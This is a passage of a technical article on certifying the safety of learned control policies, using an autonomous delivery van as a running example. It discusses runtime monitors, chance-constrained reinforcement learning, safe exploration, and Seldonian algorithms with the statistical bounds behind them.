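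Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, apply the same reasoning to programs that must meet deadlines. They consider it reasonable to claim less than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, with s below one in 1,000 and possibly below one in 10,000. They also describe a mathematical analysis of car data networks that experts accepted as proven in 1994. Carmakers used it in at least 20 million cars before someone found a flaw in 2007. The flaw would probably not have caused missed deadlines.

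The value of s is thus a judgement, and overconfidence in it would make the claimed failure probability too low. An assessor's doubts about p and s may also be connected, for example if both channels rest on the same misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. The product is also an average over two possibilities. If s were one in 100 for a backup in the van, there would be a 99% chance that the backup had no design fault and a 1% chance that every van in the fleet had the same faulty backup. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a backup that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

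### A simple controller behind the learned one

A learned policy can serve as the complex main channel. In the *Simplex architecture*, a high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and a verified simple controller takes over when a monitor detects danger. For each command from the policy, the van's monitor would predict where the van would end up and check that it could still stop safely from there. If it could not, the van would brake instead of carrying out the command.

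As with the van's emergency brake, a catastrophe then requires two failures, so the policy only has to meet a much weaker requirement. The table divides the van's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁷ catastrophes per hour between the policy and these safeguards, and shows the failure-free tests each part needs at 95% confidence.

| Dangerous commands from the policy | Driving without one | Permitted failures of monitor and fallback | Dangerous commands handled without a failure |
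|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 hours | 300 hours | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |

Testing the van as a whole would take 15 million hours. The tests in every row would take about as long if the makers waited for the policy to produce the dangerous commands naturally. For example, collecting 15,000 commands at one per 1,000 hours would take 15 million hours. The makers save time only if they can stage the dangerous situations or prove that the monitor and fallback work. Staged tests are valid only if they match the mistakes the policy actually makes.

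### What the makers must show about the monitor

The monitor has to detect danger early enough for the fallback to work. Even a perfect brake won't help if the monitor hands over when the van is 2 metres from a pedestrian. The monitor also needs reliable information. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 2008 accident in which an Airbus A330's software mishandled faulty sensor data. That software had no independent backup, although other parts of the flight controls did.

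The hardest part of monitoring a road vehicle is getting information about its surroundings. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), machine learning is the only way to perform some essential perception tasks. A simple monitoring program can verify that the van will stop within 10 metres, but it can't detect from a camera image whether there is a pushchair 10 metres ahead. If it relies on the policy's own neural network to detect the pushchair, it will miss the pushchair whenever that network does.

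The makers also have to count false alarms. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring how much danger a monitor removes, how much remains and how much performance the system loses. A monitor that always kept the van in the depot would do very well on the first two measures, but the system would lose all its performance. On the road, unnecessary braking can also cause a crash with the vehicle behind.

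A monitor can also check the wrong thing. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty instructions, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a forbidden area. A Simplex monitor that checked only for local dangers such as collisions detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as without a monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed raised the completion rate to 73%. It still missed many faults, even though Tsai and Hariri had designed both the monitor and the faults.

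Retraining the policy can make an unchanged monitor less effective. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found in simulated driving that further training could make the policy safer but the vehicle as a whole less safe. Suppose a policy creates ten dangerous situations in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one, which leads to a crash. After retraining, the policy creates only four in the same number of hours, but they are unusual and the monitor misses two. The vehicle now crashes twice as often, even though the policy is safer. The makers therefore have to test the monitor again with every new version of the policy.

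### Safety that does not depend on the policy

Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, show how far this separation can go. *Model predictive control* plans a series of commands by simulating what they will do, carries out the first one and then plans again. Planning is slow, so Clement and colleagues trained neural networks to propose the plans. A conventional program checks each proposal in four steps:

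1. It starts with a backup plan that obeys every constraint and ends in a region where a simple controller is known to keep the machine safe.
2. It simulates the network's proposal and accepts it only if it meets the same conditions and costs at most slightly more than the backup.
3. It carries out the first command of the accepted proposal, or of the backup if it rejected the proposal.
4. It removes that command from the chosen plan and adds one from the simple controller at the end. The result is the next backup.

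With the check, a machine that has a safe plan now will have one at every later step. This holds for any network, even one that proposes random commands. In simulation, the trained networks broke a constraint in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes without the check and in none with it.

Statistics are needed only to measure performance. Clement and colleagues ran 3,000 test episodes with each network. The margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points by the formula that Khilji and colleagues used for their 256 runs.

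With 95% confidence, a robot arm would use at least 94.3% of the network's proposals on average, and its cost would differ from that of full planning by at most 2.8%. An error here only reduces efficiency somewhat, so a margin of 2.5 percentage points is acceptable, though it would be useless for demonstrating a catastrophe rate.

The proof assumes that the program has an exact model of how the machine moves, its exact position, and a safe plan at the start. In the tests, the simulated machine moved exactly as the model predicted. For two of the four machines, Clement and colleagues checked the conditions for the final safe region only numerically, at many sample points. They state that the guarantee does not cover uncertain measurements. A van with this system could safely ignore a bad plan from its policy, but it could still hit a pedestrian its sensors had missed.

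### Testing the sensors separately

The Mobileye paper *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes handling sensing errors through redundancy. Formal rules would govern the car's decisions, and several sensing subsystems, based for example on cameras, radar and laser scanners, would check one another. The makers would validate each subsystem separately.

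If three subsystems vote and each independently makes a dangerous error p times per hour, joint errors occur about 3p² times per hour. To keep that rate at or below 10⁻⁹ per hour, p can be as high as 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. Demonstrating this value of p takes about 160,000 error-free hours per subsystem, compared with 3 billion hours to demonstrate 10⁻⁹ by testing the whole system.

Shalev-Shwartz et al. assume that two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as independence predicts, where c is a modest constant. But if 1% of one subsystem's errors coincided with errors in another, c would be about 550, and that pair alone would exceed the limit by a factor of about 180. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too, because confirming that c is small means measuring extremely rare joint errors. There is some physical reason to expect a small c, since low sun blinds a camera but not a radar.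 That reason is much weaker if both subsystems use neural networks that learned from the same mislabelled examples.

### What aviation authorities propose

Aviation regulators are adapting development assurance to learned components instead of asking for a demonstrated failure rate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its version *learning assurance*. In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a component will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that the trained model will perform as well on new data. It consulted on more formal proposals from November 2025 to February 2026, but these were not yet settled rules in early 2026.

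The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which is meant to do for learned components roughly what DO-178 does for ordinary software. It was still a draft when EASA opened its consultation.

The van's policy would not fit easily into either scheme. EASA's 2024 guidance leaves reinforcement learning for later, and the draft standard focuses on models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. To use such a policy sooner, an aircraft maker would probably have to put it behind a conventional monitor and apply the strictest requirements to the monitor and its fallback. Littlewood and Rushby note that guidance for commercial aircraft already recommends this kind of architecture for complex conventional systems.

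## Writing a failure probability into the learning objective

A monitor has less to do if the policy rarely issues dangerous commands in the first place. The van's makers can aim for this during training by telling the algorithm to consider only policies that fail rarely enough:

maximize J(π), subject to P(the trajectory enters an unsafe state) ≤ δ.

The second part is a *chance constraint*, and δ is the permitted failure probability. For the van, an unsafe state is a collision that kills or seriously injures someone, and δ is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per trip. A regulator can choose δ without knowing how many points a delivery earns, but would need to know that to set a penalty.

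### A limit on the trip or on each decision

Chance constraints can cover a whole episode or a single step. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) limits the probability that any state in an episode is unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) sets a tolerance for each step.

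To turn step limits into an episode limit, researchers usually add up the step probabilities:

P(any step is unsafe) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_n.

If the sum is at most δ, the whole episode meets the limit. But the sum counts an unsafe stretch once for every step it lasts. Suppose δ is 10% and a car that gets too close to the one in front stays too close for 30 steps on average. The sum is then 30 times the share of unsafe episodes, so the algorithm will accept only policies that are unsafe in at most 0.33% of episodes, even though the designer allowed 10%.

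Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much return this can cost. For an episode with steps numbered 0 to T, the loss is at most

λ × δ × T ÷ (T + 1),

where λ measures how steeply the best achievable return rises as the limit on unsafe steps loosens. A smaller δ reduces the loss unless λ grows to compensate. In a simulated task where a robot steered around five obstacles, the bound shrank as they demanded more safety. In a second task, with longer episodes and a less flexible policy, it showed no clear decline.

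### Counting the first failure once

Adding step probabilities costs nothing if an episode can contain only one unsafe step. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, use this to turn a chance constraint into an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, the kind of problem that Safety Gym poses. The first unsafe state has a cost of 1. The system then moves to a final state where it stays forever at no further cost. The total cost of an episode is therefore either 0 or 1, and its average is the failure probability:

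E[ c(x₀, a₀) + c(x₁, a₁) + … ] = P(the trajectory enters an unsafe state).

Any algorithm that can keep an expected cost below a limit can now limit a failure probability, at least in principle.

The equality fails if costs repeat, as in the car example, or if the algorithm discounts future costs, as many do. *Discounting* multiplies a cost t steps from now by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts as only 0.0066, so a policy that crashed at that step in every episode would satisfy a limit of 1% on discounted cost.

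Wagener and colleagues keep the equality by redefining the constraint's failure probability as a weighted average over episodes of every length, with more weight on shorter episodes. This is equivalent to giving each episode a fixed chance of ending at every step. With γ = 0.99, that chance is 1%, so an episode lasts about 100 steps on average, or ten seconds of the van's driving.

This makes a limit of 1% much weaker than it sounds. A van with a constant crash probability of about one in 10,000 per decision would meet the limit, but over the 9,000 decisions of a real trip it would crash about 60% of the time. The van's makers could avoid the problem by not discounting the cost, or by setting γ to about 0.9999, which makes the average episode about as long as a trip.

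### Finding the price of a failure automatically

One way to enforce the limit is to charge for failure probability and let the algorithm adjust the price. It maximizes

J(π) + λ × [ P(safe episode) − (1 − δ) ],

where the *multiplier* λ is the price. In the version by Chen and colleagues, each unsafe episode raises λ by η × (1 − δ) and each safe one lowers it by η × δ, where η is a small step size. At δ = 5%, one unsafe episode raises the price by as much as 19 safe ones lower it. The price therefore stops drifting when exactly one episode in 20 is unsafe.

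This removes the guesswork from setting a penalty, but the guarantee applies only to an average. Take the cautious and brisk policies from the first example, with crash probabilities of one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and a limit of one in 10,000. While the penalty for crashing is low, the brisk policy scores better and the algorithm chooses it. The penalty then rises until the cautious policy scores better. Once the algorithm switches, crashes become rarer than the limit requires, so the penalty falls until the algorithm switches back. In the long run it uses the brisk policy about one time in eleven, which gives an average of exactly one crash in 10,000 trips. If the makers stop training while the algorithm is using the brisk policy, they get a policy that crashes ten times as often as the limit allows.

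Chen and colleagues prove that the policies produced during training meet the limit on average and that their average return is close to the best possible. The proof assumes that the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for each penalty weight before changing the weight again. In their experiments, the algorithm made only one small adjustment to the policy between changes.

### A gradient for the probability of safety

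To adjust a policy, the algorithm needs to know which small changes to its parameters would make it safer. Standard formulas answer this for a sum of rewards, but an episode is safe only if every one of its steps is safe, which is a product. Chen and colleagues derived a formula for this case:

∇P(safe episode) = E[ G × ( ∇log π(a₀|x₀) + ∇log π(a₁|x₁) + … ) ].

Here G is 1 if the whole episode was safe and 0 otherwise, and ∇log π(a|x) is the change in parameters that makes action a more likely in situation x. In effect, the algorithm makes every action in a safe episode a little more likely and ignores unsafe episodes.

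Discarding an episode because its last step was unsafe wastes information about the earlier steps. A second formula therefore multiplies each term by an estimate of the probability of staying safe for the rest of the episode, so an episode contributes to learning until its first unsafe state. Both formulas have the same average, but the second should be less noisy.

In one test, a simulated moon lander had to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout the landing, with a 95% safety target. For each method, ten separately trained policies made 200 landings each.

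| Method | Safe landings |
|---|---|
| No safety limit | 84.3% |
| Limit on expected cost | 89.0% |
| First formula | 93.3% |
| Second formula | 95.3% |

The second formula met the target on average, with a return close to that of the lander with no limit. But 2,000 landings are too few to demonstrate 95% safety. If we treat them as independent, the lower bound on the safety rate at 95% confidence is about 94.5%.

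In two Safety Gym tasks, policies trained with the second formula were safe 94.3% and 99.1% of the time, compared with about 89% for policies trained with a limit on expected cost. They also earned more reward than those policies, but in the first task they earned less than half as much as a policy trained with no limit.

### Aiming for a stricter limit than required

Chemical engineers often keep a process away from its limits by a margin called a *backoff*. If a reactor must stay below 100 degrees, they might train its controller to keep it below 96. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues used a program to set these margins in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020).

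The program works as follows:

1. It simulates many runs and sets a first margin for each constraint from how far the results spread around their average.
2. It trains a policy with these margins, using penalties for exceeding the tightened limits.
3. It simulates the trained policy and counts the runs that stayed within the original limits from start to end.
4. It calculates a lower bound on the probability of a safe run from this count, then adjusts the margins until the bound is as close as possible to the required value.

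The result is a stated probability of safety at a stated confidence level. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020), the group's earlier version, adjusts all the margins by one common factor, while the later paper uses a general search method. Both papers apply the idea to simulated bioreactors.

All the runs are simulated, so the guarantee depends on the model describing the uncertainty correctly. The number of runs also limits the guarantee. If all 1,000 runs are safe, the lower bound on the probability of a safe run is about 99.5% at 99% confidence, so no choice of margins could certify a failure probability much below 0.5%. Trying many margins also gives a program many chances to pass by luck, so the engineers should repeat the last check with fresh runs once they have chosen the policy.

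### Controlling the probability directly with a model

Peng and colleagues estimate the probability that a whole episode is safe directly, instead of summing the failure probabilities of its steps. Before every update, their program simulates 8,192 episodes of 80 steps each and counts the safe ones. If the share of safe episodes is high enough, the update aims only to improve the return. Otherwise, it also aims to reduce unsafe steps, and gives this aim more weight the larger the shortfall. The program speeds up learning by using a model of the car's motion to calculate how each command affects later gaps.

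The car-following results cover several other methods, including an older algorithm that limits the sum of step probabilities and one that subtracts a fixed penalty for unsafe steps.

| Method | Permitted failures | Observed failures | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct limit | 10% | 9.72% | 50.2 |
| Direct limit | 0.1% | 0.12% | 44.0 |
| Limit on the sum | 10% | 0.28% | 31.8 |
| Limit on the sum | 0.1% | 0.57% | 29.9 |
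| Fixed penalty of 20 | No set limit | 0% | 43.1 |
| Fixed penalty of 10 | No set limit | 99.82% | 196.1 |

The older algorithm was over 99% safe when 90% was enough, and Peng and colleagues attribute this to the sum. That probably explains only part of its low reward, because the fixed penalty of 20 produced an even safer policy that earned 35% more. When the limit was stricter, the older algorithm failed more often and exceeded the limit, which a cautious bound can't explain, so it may simply have learned badly.

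Designers want a direct limit on failure probability because a small change in a fixed penalty can greatly change how often the policy fails. Halving the penalty turned a policy with no observed failures into one that failed almost every time.

There is no proof that a finite number of episodes is enough for the direct method. The method approaches the limit from the unsafe side, so policies produced during training can be dangerous, though only in simulation. Its measurements also become imprecise when the limit is strict. At a failure probability of 0.1%, for example, a batch of 8,192 episodes contains about eight failures, give or take three.

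### Keeping track of a safety budget

Some harms build up over time, such as wear on a power line from repeated overloads. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) limits the probability that the total discounted cost of an episode exceeds a budget d. The same constraint can cover a single catastrophe, but d has to be very small because discounting reduces the cost of a crash that happens late in the episode.

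Their method treats the unspent budget as part of the situation. Let q(x, b, h) be the probability of eventually overspending, starting from situation x at step h with budget b left. If the policy takes action a, then

q(x, b, h) = Σ P(x′ | x, a) × q(x′, b − charge, h + 1),

where the sum runs over every possible next situation x′. At the end, q is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 if it is not. A program can therefore start from the end and work backwards, one step at a time, to the probability for the whole episode. It rounds the budget down and the charges up, so rounding can't hide a violation.

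The makers don't know the transition probabilities P, so they estimate them by trying every action in every situation many times. For each step, the program uses the most dangerous probabilities that are consistent with the data. The same samples support a bound for every policy at once, including one that the program chooses after seeing them. Lu and Yi prove that, with enough samples, the program will probably return a policy that meets the limit and earns nearly as much as the best policy that meets it with some safety margin. They also prove that no method can do this with far fewer samples in the worst case.

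The proof requires a finite list of situations and actions, few possible outcomes for each action, and a planner that can solve the remaining optimization problem. The van's possible camera images alone are too numerous to list. A second algorithm learns from whole episodes without estimating transition probabilities. It guarantees only that small changes would barely improve the policy it finds, and it tests that policy on fresh episodes before accepting it. Both algorithms can also output "no acceptable policy found".

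Lu and Yi tested the first algorithm on a simulated power network with a battery, limiting the probability that the overload would exceed its budget to 15%. With 5,000 samples for each combination of situation and action, the algorithm found the best policy under this limit in all 60 trials. That policy's return was 4.464, about 0.2% higher than the 4.455 achieved by the best mixture of policies under a limit on expected cost strict enough to guarantee the same 15%.

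### Why small limits are hard to learn

These experiments permitted failure probabilities between 0.1% and 15%, while the van's limit is 0.000005% per trip. To estimate a small probability p with a typical error of 10% of p, an algorithm needs to observe about 100 failures, which takes about 100 ÷ p episodes. The last column of the table uses the batch size from the car-following experiment.

| Failure probability per episode | Episodes for a 10% error | Chance that a batch of 8,192 has no failure |
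|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 900 | Practically 0 |
| 10⁻³ | 100,000 | 0.03% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 million | 99.2% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ (the van) | 2 billion | 99.96% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 100 billion | 99.999% |

For the van, 10,000 computers running in real time would need almost six years to simulate 2 billion trips. The algorithm would need a new estimate after every substantial change to the policy.

A batch without a failure also gives the algorithm nothing to learn from. The ∇log terms in the gradient formula average to zero over all episodes, so the safe episodes add exactly what the failed ones would subtract. If every episode in a batch is safe, the calculated change is pure noise. The multiplier has a similar problem. At the van's limit, one crash raises the multiplier by as much as 20 million safe trips lower it, so it would barely move for years and then jump.

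Importance sampling can supply more failures, but each policy update may change which situations are dangerous, so the developers would have to search again for the new ones.

Lu and Yi can calculate the probability of a rare event without observing it if the event consists of several common steps. This doesn't help with a catastrophe that can happen in a single step. With 5,000 samples of an action, their program has to allow a chance of at least 0.17% for an outcome that never appeared. Their second algorithm needs even more data because its final check uses a general-purpose margin. To accept a policy at a limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence, it would need about 1.8 million fresh episodes even if none of them failed, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three.

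Another approach is to assume a distribution for the rare events. Pfrommer and colleagues note that checking a very small tolerance by sampling would take prohibitively many samples, so they calculate the failure probability from a normal distribution instead. To keep the chance of crossing a boundary below one in 1,000, the average position has to stay 3.1 standard deviations away from it, and for one in a billion, 6.0. Making the limit a million times stricter therefore only about doubles the distance. But the one-in-a-billion figure depends entirely on the assumed distribution, and a rare gust of wind or a sensor fault that doesn't follow the normal curve could make it wrong by many orders of magnitude.

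### Failures during training

Limiting the final policy's failure probability doesn't limit the number of failures during training. In Chen and colleagues' obstacle task, the average share of safe episodes settled near the 95% target over 250,000 training episodes, so roughly 12,500 episodes included an unsafe state. Those failures do no harm in a simulator, but they would be unacceptable if a van were training on a public road.

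Methods for *safe exploration* limit failures during training, usually by overruling the learner. Wagener and colleagues start with a backup policy that is safe but may be bad at the task, such as braking to a stop. Whenever the learner proposes an action, a program estimates how much more likely a failure would become than if the backup acted. If the increase exceeds a threshold, the backup takes over. The learner receives a penalty, as though the episode had ended there, so an ordinary learning algorithm gradually stops proposing such actions. Because the program compares each action with the backup, it doesn't intervene where the backup would be no safer.

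With perfect estimates and a threshold of zero, training is at least as safe as always using the backup. Estimation errors and a higher threshold weaken this guarantee, and they weaken it more in longer episodes. With γ = 0.99, an allowance of one in 10,000 per step can raise the failure probability by one percentage point.

After training, the makers can remove the program and run the learned policy alone. The failure probability can then rise by as much as the gap between the policy's score and the best possible score. Scores in this setting can reach 100, so guaranteeing the van's limit would require a policy within 0.00000005 points of the best. No practical algorithm for large neural networks can be shown to come that close.

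In simulations of a small robot and a two-legged running machine, this method caused far fewer violations in training than three algorithms for constrained problems. One version, which used a rule of thumb to decide when to intervene, had no violations during training, but its policy was consistently unsafe without the protection. A lack of violations in training therefore doesn't show that the policy is safe on its own. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably left the learner with no permitted action in some situations, so it could not learn to avoid intervention.

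Pfrommer and colleagues protect the learner with a planner. At each step, the planner changes the learner's proposed range of actions as little as possible while keeping the predicted chance of an unsafe state below a tolerance ε. Over T training steps, the expected number of unsafe states is at most ε × T. This limit rises as training continues. With a tolerance of one in 1,000, it reaches 1,000 unsafe states after a million steps.

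In their experiment, a simulated drone completed a million training steps without a violation, partly because they made the planner's safe region slightly smaller than the real one. By the rule of three, this supports an upper limit of about three violations per million steps. At that rate, 2.7% of trips as long as the van's could still include a violation. The planner also had an exact linear model of the drone's motion. Someone training a policy on real roads would have no such model and could not look for the policy's errors over a million steps without risking harm.

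### Using up the whole allowance

When taking risks increases return, an algorithm that maximizes return does not push the failure probability below its limit. With the direct limit, the following car used 9.72 of the 10 percentage points of failure probability it was allowed, and the moon lander used 4.7 of 5. This is deliberate in the car-following method, which gives safety no weight once the policy meets the limit.

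Whether this is a fault depends on what the limit means. If a regulator has judged that one catastrophe in 20 million trips is acceptable, a van that causes catastrophes at exactly that rate is acceptable too, as it would be under the European rail rules. Under the British ALARP principle, the makers would also have to consider how much benefit came from the last part of the risk. In the car-following task, going from no observed failures to a failure rate of 0.12% raised the reward by about 2%, and going on to 9.72% raised it by another 14%. An engineer might well decide from these figures that the first gain was not worth any risk. The algorithm can't make that judgement, because its only safety requirement is to stay below δ. The makers can encourage a lower failure rate by keeping a moderate penalty for failures alongside the limit, or they can train several policies with different limits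 and compare them.

A policy exactly at its limit is also very hard to certify, because a policy must be almost sixty times as safe as the limit requires to pass a failure-free test reliably. To demonstrate a rate of one catastrophe in 20 million trips, the van's makers should therefore train for a limit of about one in a billion, which makes failures to learn from rarer by the same factor.

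## Learning only what the data can certify

The van's makers can also build the safety test into the learning algorithm, so that it returns a new policy only if held-out data support that policy's safety. If the data are too weak, the algorithm returns nothing and the makers keep their current policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) did this for a policy's average return. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to any measure of harm that a user can estimate from data, and called such methods *Seldonian algorithms*, after Isaac Asimov's character Hari Seldon.

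### The chance of a wrong certificate

A Seldonian algorithm has to satisfy

P( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the data, a is the algorithm and a(D) is the policy it returns. The function g measures undesirable behaviour, and a value above zero means too much of it. The probability refers to repeating the whole procedure with fresh data, so at most a fraction δ of the runs would return a policy with g above zero.

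So δ is the chance of a wrong certificate, not the permitted catastrophe rate that it stood for in a chance constraint. Setting δ to 5% puts no limit on crashes until the makers write a tolerable rate into g, for example

g(π) = P(catastrophe on one trip with policy π) − 0.001.

The algorithm may then return a policy with more than one catastrophe in 1,000 trips in at most 5% of runs.

In their reinforcement learning example, Thomas and colleagues define g as the increase in harm over the policy already in use. If harm is the yes-or-no score for a catastrophe, g is the new policy's catastrophe probability minus the old one's. A machine that replaces a dangerous one is then allowed to be just as dangerous, as with the Concorde and rail figures.

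The guarantee counts "no solution found" as a safe result, so δ is easy to misread. Suppose the algorithm ran on 100 data sets and found no solution for 94, returned an unsafe policy for five and returned a safe policy for one. This would satisfy the guarantee at δ = 5%, even though five of the six returned policies would be unsafe. Something like this can happen when nearly every candidate policy is slightly too dangerous.

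### From recorded trips to a policy

The algorithm has four steps:

1. It divides the recorded trips into a training set and a test set.
2. It uses the training set to choose one candidate policy that should earn a high return and pass the test.
3. It uses the test set to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's g at confidence 1 − δ.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is at or below zero. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

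The algorithm returns an unsafe policy only if it calculates a bound at or below zero when the true g is above zero. Such a bound is wrong, which happens with probability at most δ. This argument holds only if the test trips were not used to choose the candidate, because a search favours policies that look safe by chance on the trips it uses. If an algorithm tested two unsafe policies on the same trips and returned whichever passed, its chance of error could be as high as 2δ, and a real search compares far more than two policies.

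In the 2015 version, Thomas and colleagues put a fifth of the trips in the training set and the rest in the test set. With few training trips, the search tended to find candidates that looked excellent and then failed the test. They reduced this problem by mixing each candidate with the original policy. For example, if the original policy takes an action 40% of the time and makes up half of the mixture, the new policy takes that action between 20% and 70% of the time.

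### Three thousand trips or 1.5 million

Suppose the van completes every test trip without a catastrophe, and the makers want to show with 95% confidence that the catastrophe rate is at most 0.001 per trip. The exact binomial calculation, which is the source of the rule of three, requires 2,995 test trips. Test trips are four-fifths of the data, so the makers need 3,744 trips in total.

*Hoeffding's inequality*, the general-purpose formula that Khilji and colleagues applied to their 256 runs, requires about 500 times as many. It works for the average of any independent results between 0 and 1, and gives the bound

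p ≤ (catastrophes ÷ n) + √( ln(1/δ) ÷ (2n) ).

With no catastrophes, the square root has to be at most 0.001, so

n = ln 20 ÷ (2 × 0.001²) ≈ 1.5 million.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the results, so its margin must be wide enough for results that vary as much as coin tosses, even though catastrophes on one trip in 1,000 vary far less. The margin also shrinks only with the square root of the number of trips, so demonstrating a limit ten times lower takes a hundred times as many trips.

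In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) proposed a bound that accounts for how much the results vary, so it comes much closer to the exact calculation. Their policy improvement algorithm also uses this bound.

| Bound at 95% confidence | Clean test trips for a limit of 10⁻³ | Clean test trips for a limit of 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 2,995 | 3.0 billion |
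| Variance-based | 8,600 | 8.6 billion |
| Hoeffding | 1.5 million | 1.5 billion billion |
| Student's t-test | 2 | 2 |

With 10,000 computers simulating quarter-hour trips in real time, testing for a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁹ would take less than nine years with the exact test and about 4 billion years with the Hoeffding test.

Student's t-test, in the last row of the table, can certify an unsafe policy. It calculates its margin from the spread of the observed results. When every result is 0, the spread is also 0, so the upper bound on the catastrophe rate is zero after only two trips. A policy that crashes on one trip in 100 has a 37% chance of completing a 100-trip test without a crash, and it would then be certified for any catastrophe rate, however low.

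The t-test assumes that the average of the results is normally distributed, which is badly wrong when failures are too rare to appear in the data. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption of this kind. The assumption can be reasonable for everyday harms, but makers who want to limit catastrophes should use the exact bound.

### Judging a policy by another policy's trips

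The exact bound requires trips that the van made with the candidate policy itself. If the candidate might be dangerous, the makers would prefer to judge it from trips that the old policy has already made. They can do this with importance sampling, which here corrects for differences in the policies' actions instead of differences in traffic. A trip's weight is

w = [π_new(a₀|x₀) ÷ π_old(a₀|x₀)] × [π_new(a₁|x₁) ÷ π_old(a₁|x₁)] × …,

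with one ratio for every decision. The average of each trip's return times its weight is an estimate of the new policy's average return.

The ratios multiply, so small differences between the policies can produce huge weights. Suppose the old policy chooses between two commands with equal probability at each of 100 steps, and the new one chooses them 55% and 45% of the time. Each step then contributes a ratio of 1.1 or 0.9. A trip in which the old policy happened to choose the favoured command every time has a weight of

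1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 14,000,

while a trip with the other command every time has a weight of about 0.00003.

Such extreme trips almost never happen, and the variance of the weights is only about 1.7. But Hoeffding's inequality depends on the largest possible weight, which multiplies the number of trips required by about 190 million. The variance-based bound avoids much of this increase by capping very large results. A cap can only lower the estimated return, so the lower bound on the return remains valid.

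For safety, the makers should apply the weights to safe trips rather than to crashes. If the new policy uses a command that the old one never tried, the weighted share of safe trips will be too low on average, which errs on the side of caution. A weighted count of crashes would miss any crashes that the new command causes.

Even with moderate weights, showing a low crash rate this way takes many recorded trips. With a variance of 1.7, a policy that never crashed would need about 4.6 million of them for an even chance of passing at a limit of 0.001, using a normal approximation. If the van drove with the new policy, 2,995 trips would be enough. Over the 9,000 decisions of a real trip, the same 55% and 45% choices would give the weights a variance of about 10³⁹. To keep the variance at 1.7, the new policy could choose its favoured command at most 50.5% of the time.

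### Advertisements, grades and insulin

Thomas and colleagues tested their 2015 algorithm on a small grid, a simulated car climbing a hill, and an advertising problem built from a large company's data. They set δ to 5% and counted a policy as safe if its average return was at least the original policy's estimated return. On the hill-climbing task, the cautious variance-based bound allowed an improvement after 900 episodes, or 400 with the method for mixing policies. A resampling method that relies on an approximation needed as few as 50 episodes.

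Fewer than 0.6% of the certificates in the hill-climbing task were wrong, and none were wrong in the other two tasks. The advertising results come from ten trials per method, which is too few to check an error rate of 5%. None of these tasks included a catastrophe, so the certificates covered only average performance.

Seldonian algorithms can also limit unfair predictions. Using records of 43,303 Brazilian students, Thomas and colleagues predicted university grades from entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Their algorithm kept the expected errors for men and women within 0.05 of each other with a probability of about 95%.

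The most relevant experiment for learned control is a simulated treatment for type 1 diabetes. The policy calculates how much insulin a person should inject before a meal, and each episode lasts one day. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar enough to cause a coma or death. The researchers defined g as the increase in average harm from low blood sugar compared with the original policy, with especially large penalties for dangerously low levels.

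A standard algorithm often chose policies that made low blood sugar more common, although its score also penalized this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, which puts a 95% upper limit of about 1.5% on the chance of a wrong certificate. It found safe improvements with one to five months of data. These results are good evidence that the method worked in this simulator, but the certificate concerned an average.

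### An average that hides rare harm

An average can improve while the worst outcomes become more common, as with the van's brisk policy. Suppose a day with mildly low blood sugar scores 1 and a day with a coma scores 1,000.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Days with mildly low blood sugar | 10% | 5% |
| Days with a coma | 1 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| Average harm per day | 0.11 | 0.10 |

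The new policy meets a limit on average harm, although it causes five times as many comas. Five months of data under the new policy probably wouldn't show this increase, because there is a 99% chance that no coma would occur in that time.

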